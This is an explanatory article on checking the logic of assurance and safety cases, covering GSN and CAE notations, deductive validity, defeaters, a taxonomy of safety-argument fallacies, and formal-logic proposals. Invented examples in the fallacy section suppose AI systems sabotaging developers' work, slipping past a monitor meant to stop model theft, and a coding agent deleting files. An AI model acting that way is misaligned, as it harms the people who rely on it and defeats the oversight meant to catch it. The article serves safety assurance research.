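# Checking the logic of assurance cases for AI systems

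## What an assurance case is and when an argument is sound

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in Britain, also requires the argument to be "reasoned and compelling" and to show that the system will do what its makers intend in a defined use and environment. The top-level claim is the statement that the whole case supports, for example "this infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". The evidence includes test reports, hazard analyses and review records, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough for that claim.

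Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that ordinary safety standards generally list only the evidence a developer must produce. An assurance case adds a written argument, so a reader can check separately whether the evidence is good and whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

### Origins and readers

Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Piper Alpha killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that offshore operators make their own case for safety instead of working under the older permit regime. The reformers wanted operators to work out their hazards for themselves rather than just complete checklists. According to Rushby, reportable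 accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade.

The practice of including an explicit argument in a safety case came from the nuclear industry. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for its emergency shutdown system. Engineers had no good way to account for computers in the British safety case, so they began to require an argument that led from the evidence to the safety goals. For years afterwards, authors wrote this argument in running prose that made it hard to find. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whose 1995 account Rushby quotes, had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the reasoning in them, a problem that diagram notations remedied.

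The readers of a case are the system's developers, independent assessors and the authorities that decide whether the system may go into use. The rail, nuclear, defence, oil and gas, and medical device industries all use safety cases, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires one for infusion pumps. AI model developers now write them too. Having a safety case does not guarantee that a system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

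### Two notations

Most authors draw their arguments in one of two diagram languages. The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and Adelard, a London firm, developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

GSN has six elements. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, holds a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the reasoning between a goal and the goals beneath it. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. A context box holds background such as a definition or a reference to a document. An oval marked "A" holds an assumption, which the author deliberately leaves without support. An oval marked "J" holds a justification, which gives the author's reason for a goal or a strategy. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and may run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. Arrows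 with hollow heads attach contexts, assumptions and justifications. The diagram must not contain loops, so no goal can end up supporting itself.

CAE has the three elements in its name, and Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. Rushby finds the two languages much alike apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows, though CAE puts more weight on the text that justifies each step. CAE arguments combine five standard steps, or blocks, which Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived by analysing the structure of real cases.

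| Step | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into claims about parts | A program raises no runtime exceptions because none of its components does |
| Substitution | Carries a claim over from one thing to an equivalent thing | A medical device is acceptable because it is substantially equivalent to an accepted one |
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | "Safe" becomes a limit on the probability of failure |
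| Calculation | Works out a claim from other claims | Average retrieval time follows from the cache time, the memory time and how often the data is in the cache |
| Evidence incorporation | Rests a claim directly on evidence | The tests reached the required coverage and found no faults |

A block usually also has a side-claim, which states the condition under which the subclaims support the claim above them. Side-claims are needed in decomposition, when a claim about a system is broken into claims about its parts. Rushby remarks that nobody can argue that an aeroplane is safe because its wheels, rudder and wings are safe. Safety in general does not carry over from the parts to the whole, although the absence of runtime exceptions does. Sometimes the subclaims have to differ from part to part. For example, a system meets a limit of 10 milliseconds if its three subsystems take at most 3, 4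 and 2 milliseconds, provided the mechanism that joins them adds at most 1.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, separate what the evidence is from what it means. For example, "The tests reached this coverage without a fault" reports a measurement. To get from that to the claim "The program contains no unreachable code", the case's author needs a further substitution step, which a reader may dispute.

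### One argument drawn twice

Hawkins illustrates his method with an argument about three hazards of an insulin infusion pump: hypoglycaemia (too little blood sugar), hyperglycaemia (too much) and infection. Suppose an author wants to show that all of the pump's hazards are managed, and that the hazard log lists these three.

In GSN, the top goal is a rectangle containing "All hazards are managed". Solid-headed arrows run down from it to two more goals, "Hazard identification was adequate" and "All identified hazards are managed". A circle under the first of these cites the hazard analysis report. A parallelogram under the second contains "Argument over each hazard in the log", and a context box beside it identifies the log. Three more goals sit below the parallelogram, one per hazard, each with a circle under it that cites a test or an analysis.

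In CAE, the same author would keep the top-level claim and put a single argument node beneath it that decomposes the claim by hazard. Three subclaims feed into the node, each with its own evidence: hypoglycaemia is managed, hyperglycaemia is managed, and infection is managed. "Hazard identification was adequate" becomes the side-claim, because it is the author's reason for treating these three hazards as all of them.

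Both drawings are well formed. GSN's rules cover which boxes an author may join and what grammar the text must have. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also asks that each goal be a single unambiguous statement that is either true or false. But an author could replace "Hazard identification was adequate" with "The pump is blue" and the diagram would still obey all these rules. An author who draws the arrows asserts that the lower goals are enough to support the upper one, but SCSC states that using GSN does not establish the truth of the argument. CAE's side-claim at least prompts authors to write down the connecting reason, but the notation does not test whether that reason is strong enough. People have to judge that, as *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) acknowledges, and their judgement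 is fallible and tends to confirm what they already believe.

GSN leaves more room for misunderstanding here because strategies and justifications are optional. When an author connects goals directly, readers have to supply the reasoning themselves, and Rushby warns that they may do so differently.

### Validity and soundness

Logic provides a stricter test of a step. The premises are the claims a step starts from, the conclusion is the claim it arrives at, and the inference is the reasoning that leads from the premises to the conclusion. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) summarises ISO/IEC 15026, an international standard on assurance that also uses these terms.

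The premises of a deductive step are meant to guarantee its conclusion, and the step is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. Validity depends only on form, so "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal" stays valid if "man", "mortal" and "Socrates" are consistently replaced with other terms. Rushby contrasts it with "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is dead", which is invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true. Reviewers of assurance cases can easily accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is true, since a system may well be safe even when the argument for its safety fails.

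An argument is sound in the classical sense if it is valid and all its premises are true. "All men are mortal; Spiderman is a man; therefore Spiderman is mortal" is valid and unsound. A theorem prover, a program that checks logical derivations, would accept it, because the error lies in the subject matter, and only someone who knows about Spiderman will catch it. (Bloomfield and Rushby use "sound" in a weaker sense in Assurance 2.0, their own method for building cases.)

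In an inductive step, the premises make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it. "Inductive" has other meanings in mathematics and science, but this is the one that matters for assurance. Inductive steps vary in strength, and there is no generally accepted way to measure it.

The example that follows uses two rules and one symbol. Modus ponens lets one infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Conjunction introduction lets one infer "A and B" from "A" and "B", each established separately. Conjunction introduction is needed because the steps of an assurance case nearly always have the form "if all these premises hold, then the conclusion holds", and the author must establish every premise. The universal quantifier, written ∀ and read "for every", turns a statement about one thing into a universal claim, which is a claim about every member of a class. If h stands for any hazard of the pump,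 then ∀h Managed(h) means that every hazard of the pump is managed. Anyone who accepts a universal claim must accept each instance of it.

### The hazard argument

The upper part of the GSN diagram contains this argument:

- Hazard identification was adequate.
- All identified hazards are managed.
- Therefore, all hazards are managed.

This argument is invalid, although it sounds reasonable and real cases contain many steps like it. Suppose the pump can also give the patient an electric shock. A competent team followed the accepted method of hazard analysis and documented its work properly, but did not think of the shock. The identification was adequate by any normal standard, and all three hazards in the log have controls, so the premises are true. The conclusion is false because the shock has no control. One imaginable situation like this is enough to show that the premises do not guarantee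 the conclusion.

In symbols, the premise about identified hazards is ∀h (Identified(h) → Managed(h)), where the arrow means "if … then", and the conclusion is ∀h Managed(h). Deriving the conclusion requires a further premise that every hazard was identified. "Hazard identification was adequate" does not state this, because it describes only how well people did the work. Good work makes a complete list more likely, so the step is inductive, and perhaps strong.

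Replacing "hazard identification was adequate" with "hazard identification found every hazard", or ∀h Identified(h), makes the argument deductive. By the new premise, any given hazard of the pump was identified. Since every identified hazard is managed, if this hazard was identified, it is managed. By modus ponens, it is managed. The reasoning doesn't depend on which hazard was chosen, so every hazard is managed.

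Small changes of wording can undo the repair. SCSC's sample argument has the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified". This premise supports only the conclusion that all credible hazards are managed, so an author who wants to leave "credible" out of the top-level claim needs a further reason to set the other hazards aside. An author could also define "adequate" to mean "found every hazard". That makes the step valid, but records of a qualified team and an accepted method no longer establish the premise. Proving adequacy in the modest sense and then relying on the strong sense is equivocation, a fallacy that reviewers have found in published safety cases.

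More generally, Rushby argues that if premises p₁ to pₙ only suggest a conclusion c, there should be a missing premise a that would make the step valid. If nobody can imagine such a premise, the step must be fallacious. An author can instead keep the premises as they are and weaken the conclusion to "c, or else a is false". For the pump, the conclusion becomes "either all hazards are managed or the identification missed one", which is valid but not much use to a regulator.

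The lower part of the diagram has a similar but harmless gap. Conjunction introduction combines the separate claims about hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia and infection into the claim that all three are managed. The author must add that the log lists no other hazards to conclude that "all identified hazards are managed", and a reader can check that in the log. No document lists every possible hazard. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, think it unlikely that a hazard analysis will ever find them all, if only because environments change and people use systems in unforeseen ways.

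The repair leaves as much doubt as before, but moves it from the step into a premise, where a reader can see it and ask for evidence. Rushby thinks this is reason enough to require every reasoning step in a case to be deductive, while Hawkins accepts that most safety arguments are inductive.

### Toulmin's model and the kinds of defeater

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave a different account of such arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He thought formal logic misrepresents how people reason in practice, where true premises often support a conclusion without proving it. His model, which strongly influenced both GSN and CAE, has six parts, and the hazard argument fits them well.

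The claim is that all of the pump's hazards are managed. The data are the facts offered in support, here the records of the team's search and the log with its controls. The warrant is the premise that explains why the data support the claim, such as "a search of this kind finds the hazards of a pump of this kind". People often leave the warrant unstated, but they can write it in CAE's side-claim. Backing is support for the warrant, such as the method's record on earlier pumps. The qualifier is a word or phrase, such as "presumably", that shows how firmly the author holds the claim. The rebuttal consists of the exceptions, such as "unless the pump has a hazard of a kind that the method does not find".

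Rushby observes that assurance cases seem not to use the qualifier, and he thinks any case that is not fully deductive should mark which steps are deductive and which are inductive. Without these marks, the top claim "all hazards are managed" reads the same whether the premises prove it or only make it probable.

Rushby is otherwise critical of Toulmin's influence. In classical logic, people who agree on the premises and the rules have to accept the conclusion, whatever the subject. Toulmin gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter. That may suit disputes in ethics or aesthetics, where the parties share few premises, but Rushby considers doubts about a pump to be doubts about the world, which authors can write into the premises without changing the logic. Goodenough and colleagues side with Toulmin and treat assurance arguments as defeasible, meaning that later information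 can overturn a conclusion even if the premises gave good reason for it.

Such information is a defeater, meaning a stated doubt about a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* also includes undermining defeaters.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think an argument's conclusion is false. Suppose a nurse reports an electric shock from the pump, and the pump has no control against shocks. Then the claim that all hazards are managed is false, however good the argument for it looked. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) gives a similar example, in which the presence of a hazard contradicts a claim that the system is safe.

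An undermining defeater attacks a premise. For example, if nobody with clinical experience took part in the hazard identification, the identification was inadequate and the argument loses one of its supports, although the team may have found every hazard by luck. If an identified hazard turns out to have no working control, the premise that identified hazards are controlled is false and so is the conclusion, so the same fact undermines the premise and rebuts the conclusion. If the reviewer learns only that the control was tested on an older model of the pump, the premise has lost its evidence but may still be true.

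An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. Suppose teams that used the accepted method well still missed serious hazards in earlier pumps. Someone could then accept both premises without being justified in accepting the conclusion, even though this evidence doesn't make either premise false or show that this pump has an unmanaged hazard.

Goodenough and colleagues work through a software example with the same structure. A program has four basic blocks, which are stretches of code with one entrance and one exit, and the question is whether it contains an error that would show up every time the faulty statement runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks, which removes three of the four rebutting defeaters of the form "there is such an error in this block". They write the resulting confidence as 3/4, meaning that three of the four listed doubts are gone, not that confidence is 75%.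 The next step in the argument is that if no block contains such an error, the program contains none. The undercutting defeater for this step is "not all basic blocks have been identified", which is the same gap as in the hazard argument. The count of doubts also has this gap, since it covers only the doubts that someone thought of.

Authors cannot always remove a defeater. If they assess its risk and accept it, it stays in the case as a residual doubt.

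The kind of defeater also depends on how the author has worded the argument. If the premise is "hazard identification was adequate", the possibility of a missed hazard undercuts the step. Changing the premise to "hazard identification found every hazard" makes the step valid, so no undercutting defeater can succeed against it. The possibility of a missed hazard then becomes a doubt about whether the premise is true, and the reviewer can ask the people who wrote the hazard log how they know it is complete.

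## Three industrial safety cases examined for fallacies

A fallacy is a common kind of faulty reasoning that can look convincing. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) examined published safety cases to find out whether fallacies were common and which kinds occurred. The researchers, from the University of Virginia and NASA, had analysed failed safety-critical systems, including a low-altitude warning system whose failure contributed to a major airline accident, and had come to suspect that safety arguments often contained bad reasoning. They used "fallacy" broadly, to include irrelevant evidence and vague wording as well as invalid steps.

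### How the authors chose and read the cases

The researchers found eight publicly available safety arguments, from air traffic management, car and rail engineering, electrical engineering, nuclear engineering and radioactive waste storage. They picked three that people without expertise in the field could follow. Because this was not a random sample, the results may not hold for the other five, let alone for the many safety cases that companies never publish.

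Two of the three cases came from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. One argued for Reduced Vertical Separation Minimums (RVSM), a plan to halve the vertical distance between aircraft at high altitude from 2,000 to 1,000 feet. It was written in prose, but the reviewers read only the nine-page GSN version in an appendix. The other was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering the whole airspace of Eurocontrol's member states, and the reviewers read two pages of GSN from it. The third case, 22 pages of bulleted text, argued that a Swiss rock formation called the Opalinus Clay is stable enough for a radioactive waste repository to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years.

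Two of the authors read each case independently, highlighting any reasoning they thought was faulty and noting why. They then pooled their notes and agreed on which described real fallacies, using the names in T. Edward Damer's textbook *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*. They judged only the arguments, not whether the airspace or the repository was safe.

### What they found

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
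|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVSM | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The small overlap in the RVSM case comes partly from how the reviewers counted. Sixteen of the 29 fallacies were instances of "using the wrong reasons", which means offering premises inappropriate to the claim. Fifteen of these were the same inference, repeated throughout the argument. Reviewer B flagged it every time, while reviewer A flagged it a few times and then ignored it. All four fallacies that both reviewers found were instances of this inference. If it counts only once, the case has 15 distinct fallacies, and the reviewers agreed on one of them.

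Differences in how the reviewers counted explain much of the gap between their totals, but not their lack of agreement. For example, each found two places where the language was ambiguous or misleading, but not the same two. Reviewer A also found more kinds of fallacy, which Greenwell and colleagues think may be due to his greater experience with logic and argumentation. They used a second reviewer to get a fuller list of fallacies, not to measure agreement.

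The reviewers thought the Opalinus Clay case the most compelling of the three. Reviewer A raised three objections, but both reviewers later agreed that one of them, a charge of arguing from ignorance, was mistaken. The other two were that the case omitted key evidence. The paper criticises the case for leaving the choice of uncertainty scenarios to a panel of experts without saying which suggestions the panel rejected and why. It also objects that the case calls its treatment of uncertainties pessimistic or conservative without giving evidence.

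The authors concluded that fallacies are prevalent in safety arguments. Two careful readers did find some in each of three published cases, two of which were preliminary. But the authors did not count the good inferences, so the error rate can't be calculated from their figures. The total of 29 fallacies in nine pages is also less significant because about half of them are the same mistake repeated.

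### Training and handovers

One claim in the RVSM argument is that "there is sufficient direct evidence of [flight crew] training design validity". Four premises support the claim, but three of them are only assertions that a specification exists for some aspect of the training programme. A detailed specification can describe a bad course, so these three premises could all be true even if the training left pilots unable to fly safely with the reduced separation.

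Rushby's test from the previous section, looking for a missing premise that would make the step valid, leads to the same conclusion. That premise would have to be something like "if the training has a specification, its design is valid", which nobody would accept. The fourth premise does concern validity and may support the claim on its own, but a reader who sees four boxes under the claim may think it has four times the support. To repair the argument, an author could move the other three premises to a claim that the training programme is fully specified, and then look for evidence of validity, such as a trial in which crews took the course and flew the new procedures correctly.

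The whole-airspace study contained two arguments for the claim that "the airspace is safe". One covered each geographic region separately, and the other relied on air traffic rules for the whole airspace. Neither addressed what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next region. Both reviewers flagged both arguments as fallacies of composition.

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to cross the boundary at 33,000 feet, while the controller on the other side has cleared another to cross at the same place and height in the opposite direction. Each controller has kept the aircraft in their own region apart and followed their region's rules, but the two aircraft are about to collide. The premise of the regional argument is ∀r Safe(r), where r is any region. The whole airspace isn't one of the regions, so the premise doesn't imply that it is safe. The author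 needs to add the premise that if every region is safe, and every handover between regions or with outside airspace is safe, then the whole airspace is safe. In CAE this would be the side-claim of a decomposition, and writing it would prompt the author to add claims about the handovers.

### The taxonomy

To help engineers without training in logic find such errors, the authors compiled a list of fallacies specific to safety arguments. They started from five general lists of 32 to 107 entries each. They removed fallacies they thought unlikely in safety arguments, merged near-duplicates, and sorted the remaining 33 into eight groups.

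| Group | What the author of the argument does | Fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Assumes the claim, or defines a term so that the claim is trivially true | Circular argument; circular definition |
| Diversionary arguments | Adds irrelevant material that can hide a weak claim | Irrelevant premise; verbose argument |
| Fallacious appeals | Relies on irrelevant authorities, concepts or comparisons | Appeals to common practice, to improper or anonymous authority, to money and to novelty; association fallacy; genetic fallacy |
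| Mathematical fallacies | Misuses probability or statistics | Faith in probability; gambler's fallacy; insufficient sample size; pseudo-precision; unrepresentative sample |
| Unsupported assertions | States a claim without evidence | Arguing from ignorance; unjustified comparison; unjustified distinction |
| Anecdotal arguments | Shows that a claim holds in some circumstances but not in general | False dichotomy; damning the alternatives; correlation implies causation; destroying the rule; destroying the exception |
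| Omission of key evidence | Leaves out evidence that the argument needs | Omission of key evidence; oversimplification; ignoring available counter-evidence; fallacious composition; fallacious division |
| Linguistic fallacies | Uses misleading language | Ambiguity; equivocation; suppressed quantification; vacuous explanation; vagueness |

An early version of the taxonomy used Damer's three categories: relevance (the premises have no bearing on the claim), acceptability (the inference is inherently faulty) and sufficiency (there is too little evidence). This scheme was dropped because a reviewer would have to know what was wrong with an argument before looking it up. It was also hard to apply. For example, Damer did not class composition as a sufficiency fallacy, although more evidence can sometimes fix it. The eight groups that replaced the scheme mostly follow the type of argument, so a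 reviewer reading test statistics can go straight to the mathematical fallacies.

The final list omits two fallacies that the reviewers had found in the RVSM case, "hasty inductive generalization" (four instances) and "drawing the wrong conclusion" (three). The authors left out the first because its definition was so broad that it covered most of the other fallacies. Any such list involves some arbitrary choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which hosts the longest of the five source lists, notes that researchers disagree about how to define "fallacy" and about which taxonomy is best.

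### Six fallacies with invented AI examples

All the AI examples in this part are invented.

A circular argument uses its own conclusion as a premise, perhaps reworded. A developer might argue that a chatbot's reports about its own goals are truthful because the chatbot is honest, and that it is honest because it reports that honesty is one of its goals. Inferring a claim from itself is valid, but it gives a doubter no reason to believe the claim. GSN forbids loops of arrows, but an author can still restate the top claim in a lower box.

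Equivocation means using a term in different senses in different parts of an argument. For example, a developer might argue, "This model is aligned. Aligned models do not sabotage their developers' work. So this model will not sabotage its developers' work." If the developer supports the first premise with a survey in which users liked the model's answers, "aligned" there means only that users like the answers. The second premise is plausible only if "aligned" means that the model shares its developers' aims. Writing A for the first sense and B for the second shows that nothing in the argument leads from A to B.

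Suppressed quantification is the fallacy of not stating whether a claim is about all, most or some members of a class. For example, "The monitor detects attempts to steal the model" could mean all attempts or only most of them. If the monitor caught 97 of 100 staged attempts, the evidence supports "most", but a later step that concludes "nobody can steal the model" requires "all". A reviewer can ask the author to add the missing word and then recheck both steps.

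The airspace arguments contain the error of fallacious composition, which is inferring that a system has a property because its components have it, without considering how they interact. Suppose a company has one AI agent that reads invoices, one that approves the amounts and one that sends the money. In separate tests, each agent refuses to handle any invoice that it recognises as fraudulent. The company concludes that the three together will not pay fraudulent invoices, but when they share the work, none of them may see enough of an invoice to recognise the fraud.

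Arguing from ignorance means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. "Nobody has reported that our model gives dangerous medical advice, so it doesn't" is an example if nobody has looked. Greenwell and colleagues make an exception for arguments that cite a sufficiently exhaustive search for counter-evidence. Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher, compares this to a householder who looks inside her garage and sees no car, and stresses in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that her conclusion is only as good as her search. For the medical model, the reviewer should ask who tested it, with what questions, and whether those tests would have revealed dangerous advice.

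Oversimplification means citing results from a model of the system, such as a simulation, without showing that the model matches the real system. For example, a developer might run a coding agent on a simulated network of ten computers, find that it never deletes an important file, and conclude that it will not delete one on a customer's network. The developer has not shown that the simulation reproduces the conditions that would lead the agent to delete files, such as a full disk or a misleading folder name.

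### Tests of the taxonomy and the 2025 list of defeaters

The 2006 paper reports no trial of whether the taxonomy helps reviewers. It describes plans for controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would mark the fallacious arguments in a set, and their scores would be compared with those of a control group. In an earlier report with the same title, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight (2005) applied a version of the taxonomy to the three safety cases, but those cases had inspired the taxonomy, so it would be expected to fit them.

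Other researchers have built on the list. UL Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez focused on one of its entries in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) worked on detecting fallacies with software.

The broadest successor is the list of defeaters in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* by Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025). They searched the literature from 2004 to 2024, added their own safety arguments for small drones, and ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers. They sorted the defeaters in these arguments into seven categories: logical fallacies, contextual defeaters, evidence validity, requirements, structural weaknesses in the system's design, adversarial actions and uncertainty. Only the first category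 is mainly about inference. The others mostly concern the system, its surroundings or the evidence, as in "unless the wind is stronger than anticipated".

Gohar and colleagues adopt 18 subtypes of logical fallacy and group them under relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. They credit both the subtypes and the grouping to the 2006 paper, but the grouping is Damer's, and Greenwell and colleagues had tried and dropped it. The list of 18 includes "hasty inductive generalization" and "drawing the wrong conclusion" but has no separate entries for suppressed quantification or oversimplification.

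Some of their examples also blur the difference between a fallacy and a weak inductive step. They illustrate the gambler's fallacy with the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights had no problems, and comment that past success does not guarantee future safety. That is true, but 100 good flights are still evidence. Whether they are enough depends on how low the failure rate has to be and whether future flights will be like past ones. The gambler's fallacy is a different mistake, such as expecting a coin to land heads because it has just landed tails five times.

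Gohar and colleagues applied their taxonomy to a drone flight authorisation system that they were working on themselves. A follow-up, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), proposes a form for recording each defeater, with a field for its type. One sample card concerns a DNA circuit meant to register the order of its chemical inputs. The circuit's timing tolerances came from idealised conditions, and its output drifted in the laboratory. The card gives the type as "logical", though "evidence validity" would fit about as well, and in the 2006 taxonomy the error would be oversimplification. User studies of both the taxonomy and the cards are still to come.

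Errors of these kinds still occur. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists poorly defined terms and missing side-claims among the faults in a recent AI safety case.

### Why the taxonomy leaves out formal fallacies

A formal fallacy is a flaw in an argument's form that is still visible when you replace the terms with meaningless symbols. One example is affirming the consequent ("if A then B; B; therefore A"). Greenwell and colleagues excluded formal fallacies, arguing that they occur in deductive arguments and that a machine can verify purely deductive arguments once they are written in formal logic.

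This is a weak reason, because a machine may be able to check an argument without anyone having used one to do so, and the arguments studied were in prose and GSN. Even when someone uses a proof checker, it catches only errors of form.

The tallies support the exclusion better. Graydon went through the 45 fallacies the reviewers found and judged that none of the seven kinds was strictly formal. But the reviewers examined only three cases and may have missed some formal fallacies. Graydon adds that nobody knows how good human reviewers are at spotting them.

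The boundary is also less clear than the exclusion suggests. Graydon's list of formal fallacies includes begging the question, which the taxonomy keeps under the name "circular argument". Gohar and colleagues include "confusion of necessary and sufficient conditions" and give the example of arguing that a drone is safe because it has a collision avoidance system. This argument affirms the consequent: if the drone is safe, it has a collision avoidance system; it has one; therefore it is safe.

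A dispute over the RVSM case shows how a formal error can be hard to notice in ordinary prose. Most of the aircraft concerned had to carry an Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Eurocontrol calculated the collision risk without ACAS and argued that the real risk would be lower, because ACAS reduces risk. Ladkin (2002), in *Technical Note RVS-RR-02-03*, objected that "ACAS reduces risk" has two readings.

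The premise may mean that ACAS does not increase the risk in any situation, in which case the argument is valid. The total risk, weighted by how often each situation occurs, is then no higher with ACAS, so it stays below the target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour. But Ladkin considered the premise false. His counterexamples included an incident over Switzerland in 2000 and the mid-air collision over Lake Constance in 2002.

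The statement may instead mean that ACAS reduces risk overall, even if it increases risk in some situations. Ladkin thought that the inference then failed, and that Eurocontrol would have to estimate the risk with ACAS in each type of situation and add up the weighted results. But whether the inference fails depends on what "overall" covers, so nobody can tell whether the argument contains a formal fallacy until its author supplies the missing quantifier. If "overall" means all flights under the new separation rules, the inference is still valid, but the premise needs evidence. If it means all flights everywhere, the inference is invalid, because the dangerous situations might be more common under the new rules.

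Eurocontrol's managers met Ladkin in November 2002 and told him he had misunderstood the argument and that one of their projects had already done the calculation. Ladkin reports in *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case* that he read the project's documents and found a simulation based on a couple of days of radar data, but no such calculation. He added that the target allows one collision in 200 million flight hours, so statistics alone could support it only after about that many hours of flying.

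Recent guidance for AI can lead authors to make new formal errors. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies "guideline-based" arguments, which infer safety from adherence to recognised standards or policies, as deductive. But a system can follow every standard and still be unsafe, so the inference is invalid unless the author adds the premise that any system that follows these standards is safe. An author who accepts the classification may never state that premise, and a reviewer would then have no reason to ask for evidence of it.

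## Proposals to write assurance arguments in formal logic

Since at least 1992, researchers have suggested that software could check assurance arguments for errors if people wrote the arguments in a form that a program can process. Graydon surveyed these proposals in a paper subtitled "A Solution In Search of a Problem?"

### Three meanings of "formal"

An argument can be formal because its notation has a fixed syntax, because it uses symbols instead of words, or because its steps are deductive.

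A fixed syntax is a set of rules for which elements an author may connect. GSN and CAE already have such rules in ordinary prose, and some researchers have restated them mathematically so that software can apply them. Denney, Pai and Whiteside did this in *Hierarchical Safety Cases* (2013), which proposes GSN diagrams whose parts readers can collapse and expand on screen. Their rules do not let an author connect one goal directly to another. As Graydon notes, GSN does allow this, so software that enforced their rules would reject correct diagrams that contain such connections.

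Using symbols means writing "¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en" instead of "the thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground". The author still has to explain in words what "on_grnd" and "threv_en" stand for.

An argument can be deductive in plain English, like the argument that Socrates is mortal, and an argument written in symbols can contain a weak inductive step. But a theorem prover can check an argument's validity only if the argument is formal in all three ways.

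### What the survey found

Graydon searched four digital libraries (IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Springer Link and Google Scholar) for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument". When a search returned a long list (one search of Springer Link returned 40,283 results), he looked only at the first sixty. He kept 72 papers after reading titles and abstracts, and 20 after reading those 72 in full. He selected and described the papers by himself, and he accepts that more databases or a second researcher might have given a fuller list. His conclusions therefore apply only to those 20 papers.

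Of the 20 papers, four propose formalising only the syntax of graphical arguments. Eleven propose putting some or all of the content into symbolic, deductive logic, and four of these explicitly mention checking the result by machine. Six of the 20 claim or imply that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but none offers substantial evidence for this.

Only one paper, by Sokolsky, Lee and Heimdahl, tries to show that assurance cases contain the errors a proof checker would catch. It cites the three industrial safety cases that Greenwell and colleagues examined, but Graydon found no strictly formal fallacies among the errors in those cases. According to Graydon, only Rushby says openly that the benefits of formalization are an untested hypothesis.

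This does not show that formalisation is useless. Graydon says he hopes it will help, but he complains that nobody has checked whether it does.

### A drone's detect-and-avoid function

Brunel and Cazin (2012), in *Formal Verification of a Safety Argumentation*, wanted a tool that could decide whether a safety argument is correct while engineers are still writing requirements. Their example was the introduction of drones into ordinary air traffic. They translated the claims in a diagram of goals and subgoals into linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. "G" means "at every moment from now on", and "p U q" means that q will happen at some point and p is true until then.

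One of the claims is that the drone's "Detect and Avoid function is correct". With d for the distance to the obstacle and m for the minimum safe distance, the formula that Graydon quotes is:

G (d < m) → ((d ≠ 0) U (d > m))

Brunel and Cazin presumably meant that whenever the drone is closer to the obstacle than the minimum distance, the distance stays above zero until the drone is clear again. A collision would violate this. But in the printed formula, "G" applies only to the first bracket, so the formula means that if the drone is too close at every moment, the distance stays above zero until it exceeds the minimum. A drone that is always too close never exceeds the minimum, so the formula only rules out being too close for the whole flight. A drone that starts at a safe distance and then hits the obstacle satisfies it.

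Adding brackets around everything after "G" fixes the formula, and their omission may be only a printing error. But both versions are grammatical, so a syntax checker would accept either. Only a person who knows what the formula should mean can see that the version without brackets permits a crash. Even the corrected version does not show whether m is large enough, or whether d is the true distance or only the distance that the drone's sensors measure.

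Graydon found no evidence in Brunel and Cazin's paper that the formal argument is clear, that the whole argument can be formalised, or that informal arguments are often invalid. They wrote that the presentation matters because the argument has to convince a certification authority rather than a specialist in temporal logic.

### GSN arguments generated from program proofs

Basir, Denney and Fischer (2009) worked in the opposite direction in *Deriving Safety Cases from Automatically Constructed Proofs*, turning proofs found by a theorem prover into GSN diagrams that engineers could read. The proofs concerned properties of software, such as never reading beyond the end of an array.

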